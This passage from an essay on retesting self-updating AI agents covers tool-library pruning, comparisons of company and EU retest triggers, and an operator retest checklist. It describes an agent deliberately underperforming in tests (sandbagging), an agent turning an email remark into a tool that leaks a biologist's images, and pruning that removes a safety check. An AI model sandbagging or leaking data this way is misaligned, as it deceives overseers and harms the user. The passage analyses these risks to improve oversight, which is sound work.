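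Pruning is a counterexample to the strongest form of the claim. Test-Time Tool Evolution, for instance, deletes rarely used tools, so a library can lose tools. Whether it loses the dangerous ones is another matter. Let D be the expected number of dangerous tools, p the chance that an update adds one, and r the chance that an update removes any particular one. Then

Dₜ₊₁ = (1 − r)Dₜ + p,

and D settles at p/r. With p = 0.01 and no removal, the library would hold about ten dangerous tools after 1,000 updates. With r = 0.02, it would settle at an average of half a tool.

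However, pruning rarely used tools is unlikely to remove a dangerous tool that the agent uses every day. If r is 0.0005 for such tools, the library still holds about eight of them after 1,000 updates, nearly as many as without pruning. The same rule might also delete `check_archive`, because hostile archives are rare. Pruning by use therefore disproves the claim that libraries never shrink, but it makes the loss of protections more plausible.

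An operator can avoid much of this by keeping safety checks outside the library, where the agent can't edit or prune them. The operator can also choose which tools to delete based on the rights they need as well as how often the agent uses them.

### Following safety across updates

In their 2 October 2026 survey of 683 papers, Chen and colleagues write that an agent judging updates only by their usefulness may keep some that were safe only in their original setting. They call this a possible cause of drift, but don't claim that usefulness and safety necessarily conflict.

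They would check safety when an agent stores an update and again when it reuses that update, because the same information can gain authority in between. Suppose the agent reads an email saying that a collaborator "can have the images", meaning one particular set. The agent saves this remark as a memory, later turns it into a rule, and finally writes a tool that sends every new image to the collaborator. Each step looks small, but together they turn the remark into a standing permission that the biologist never gave.

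Testing a repair takes longer than testing an attack. One successful run proves that an attack works, but a repair has to hold everywhere the bad information might turn up again. Blocking one email doesn't show that the rule behind it is gone. An evaluator should remove the rule, let the agent continue learning and then test it again. Chen and colleagues found little evidence of this kind in the work they surveyed. They make a good case for testing over time, but they don't measure how often a safe agent becomes unsafe.

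### What triggers a new test

Nobody can run a full safety test after every change, so a rule for retesting needs a trigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set triggers for reviewing severe risks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines instead set one for deciding when a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties.

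| Rule | Trigger | Does a new tool or permission count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when a model is significantly more capable or an internal one poses significantly greater risks | Not by name, though access is part of one risk threshold |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Material changes in capability through further training, use or integrations that materially increase risk, or a serious incident, plus a decision every six months | Yes, if it materially increases risk |
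| European Commission, July 2025 | A modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute | No |

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. New permissions could therefore bring a model closer to this threshold, even if its weights stayed the same. Anthropic's regular reports also cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

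Greater capability triggers an extra analysis of a public model, but greater access does not. When Anthropic changes a safeguard, it can generally wait until a later report to describe the change, though it promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. Three to six months between reports is still a long time for an agent that writes new tools every day.

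Testing more often can lead to rushed, lower-quality tests. Anthropic (2026) explains in its published policy history that it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 for this reason.

OpenAI's trigger suits agents better because it explicitly mentions use and integrations, but OpenAI decides what counts as a material increase in risk. The six-monthly decision also has an odd exception, under which OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. Read literally, the exception would apply to a model that had gained only wider access. The separate trigger for integrations should cover that case, but only if somebody notices the added risk.

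The most useful part of OpenAI's framework for other operators is that when OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents why, along with foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. The biologist could record such a condition by writing "valid only while the agent has no access to email" next to the result from March.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes two further safety reviews that OpenAI requires, one before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its public release. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". This is the right question, but two reviews can't cover every tool or permission that people add after release.

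The Commission's measure is the least suited to agents. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and the biologist's lab fine-tunes it on 1,000 recordings of 10,000 tokens each. If each token takes about the same computation, the fine-tuning uses less than a millionth of the original compute. Training of that size can weaken refusals, but it is far below the threshold of one third of the original compute. Adding a tool or permission uses no training compute.

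The guidelines aren't entirely at fault, because the Commission wrote the compute measure to decide who counts as a provider, not when to repeat a safety test. OpenAI's trigger for integrations applies to models covered by the EU's AI Act, so the original developer may still have to respond to a new tool. Google DeepMind has used compute as a trigger for testing. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It has since revised the framework.

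All the company frameworks discussed here concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so none of them would prompt anyone to check whether the biologist's agent now leaks her results.

### Testing with strong tools in advance

A developer might reply that retesting is mostly unnecessary if the first test is demanding enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company measures the "full extent" of a model's capabilities before deployment. Two of its highest risk thresholds include tools. One covers a model that can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. The other covers a model that people could connect to laboratory equipment to make a dangerous biological agent without human help. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework its foundation in May, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's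 *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The reply is a good one for many questions about capability. If A⁺ is the action space in the test and it contains everything in the agent's real action space A, then

R(A) ⊆ R(A⁺).

A safety test should still hold if the agent can't do anything in use that it couldn't have done in the test. If a model fails at a cyberattack with a shell, internet access and expert tools, adding a calculator is unlikely to change that. One demanding test can therefore replace many small ones.

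But a model may fail to reach an outcome that its tools allow. GPT-5 won none of its attempts at the hardest MiniHack task until it had better skills, although those skills only combined commands it already had. A tool that someone writes next year could likewise let a model complete a dangerous task that it fails today. In its newer framework, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, partly because the software around models keeps improving.

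Evaluators also don't always measure a model's full ability. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, although it considered a large underestimate unlikely. A model might also perform worse in a test than in real use, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI suggests either using a test method that overcomes the problem or making a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

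The larger gap is between what a model can do and how it behaves. Almost any capable model could forward the biologist's results if it had access to her email, so she learns very little from a test of its maximum ability. She needs to know how often her agent would forward them, given her tools, her instructions and a stranger's message in the inbox. No developer can test that in advance for every customer, or for a model that the customer later fine-tunes.

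A workable division is for developers to test dangerous capabilities with the strongest tools they have, and for operators to retest behaviour when their own set-up changes. The biologist could use a short list like this:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The lab fine-tunes the model | Refusals, and resistance to hidden instructions |
| The agent writes a tool that can only read images and save outlines | The tool's own output, on held-out images |
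| The agent gains a tool that reads private data or sends data out | Every route from private data to the outside that the tool creates |
| The biologist loosens a permission | The whole agent with the new permission, using fake accounts and data |

According to this list, she needs to do only a few hand counts for a new version of `count_cells`, provided its permissions stay the same. If she wants to give the agent access to her email, she should run the last two tests before she connects the real account.
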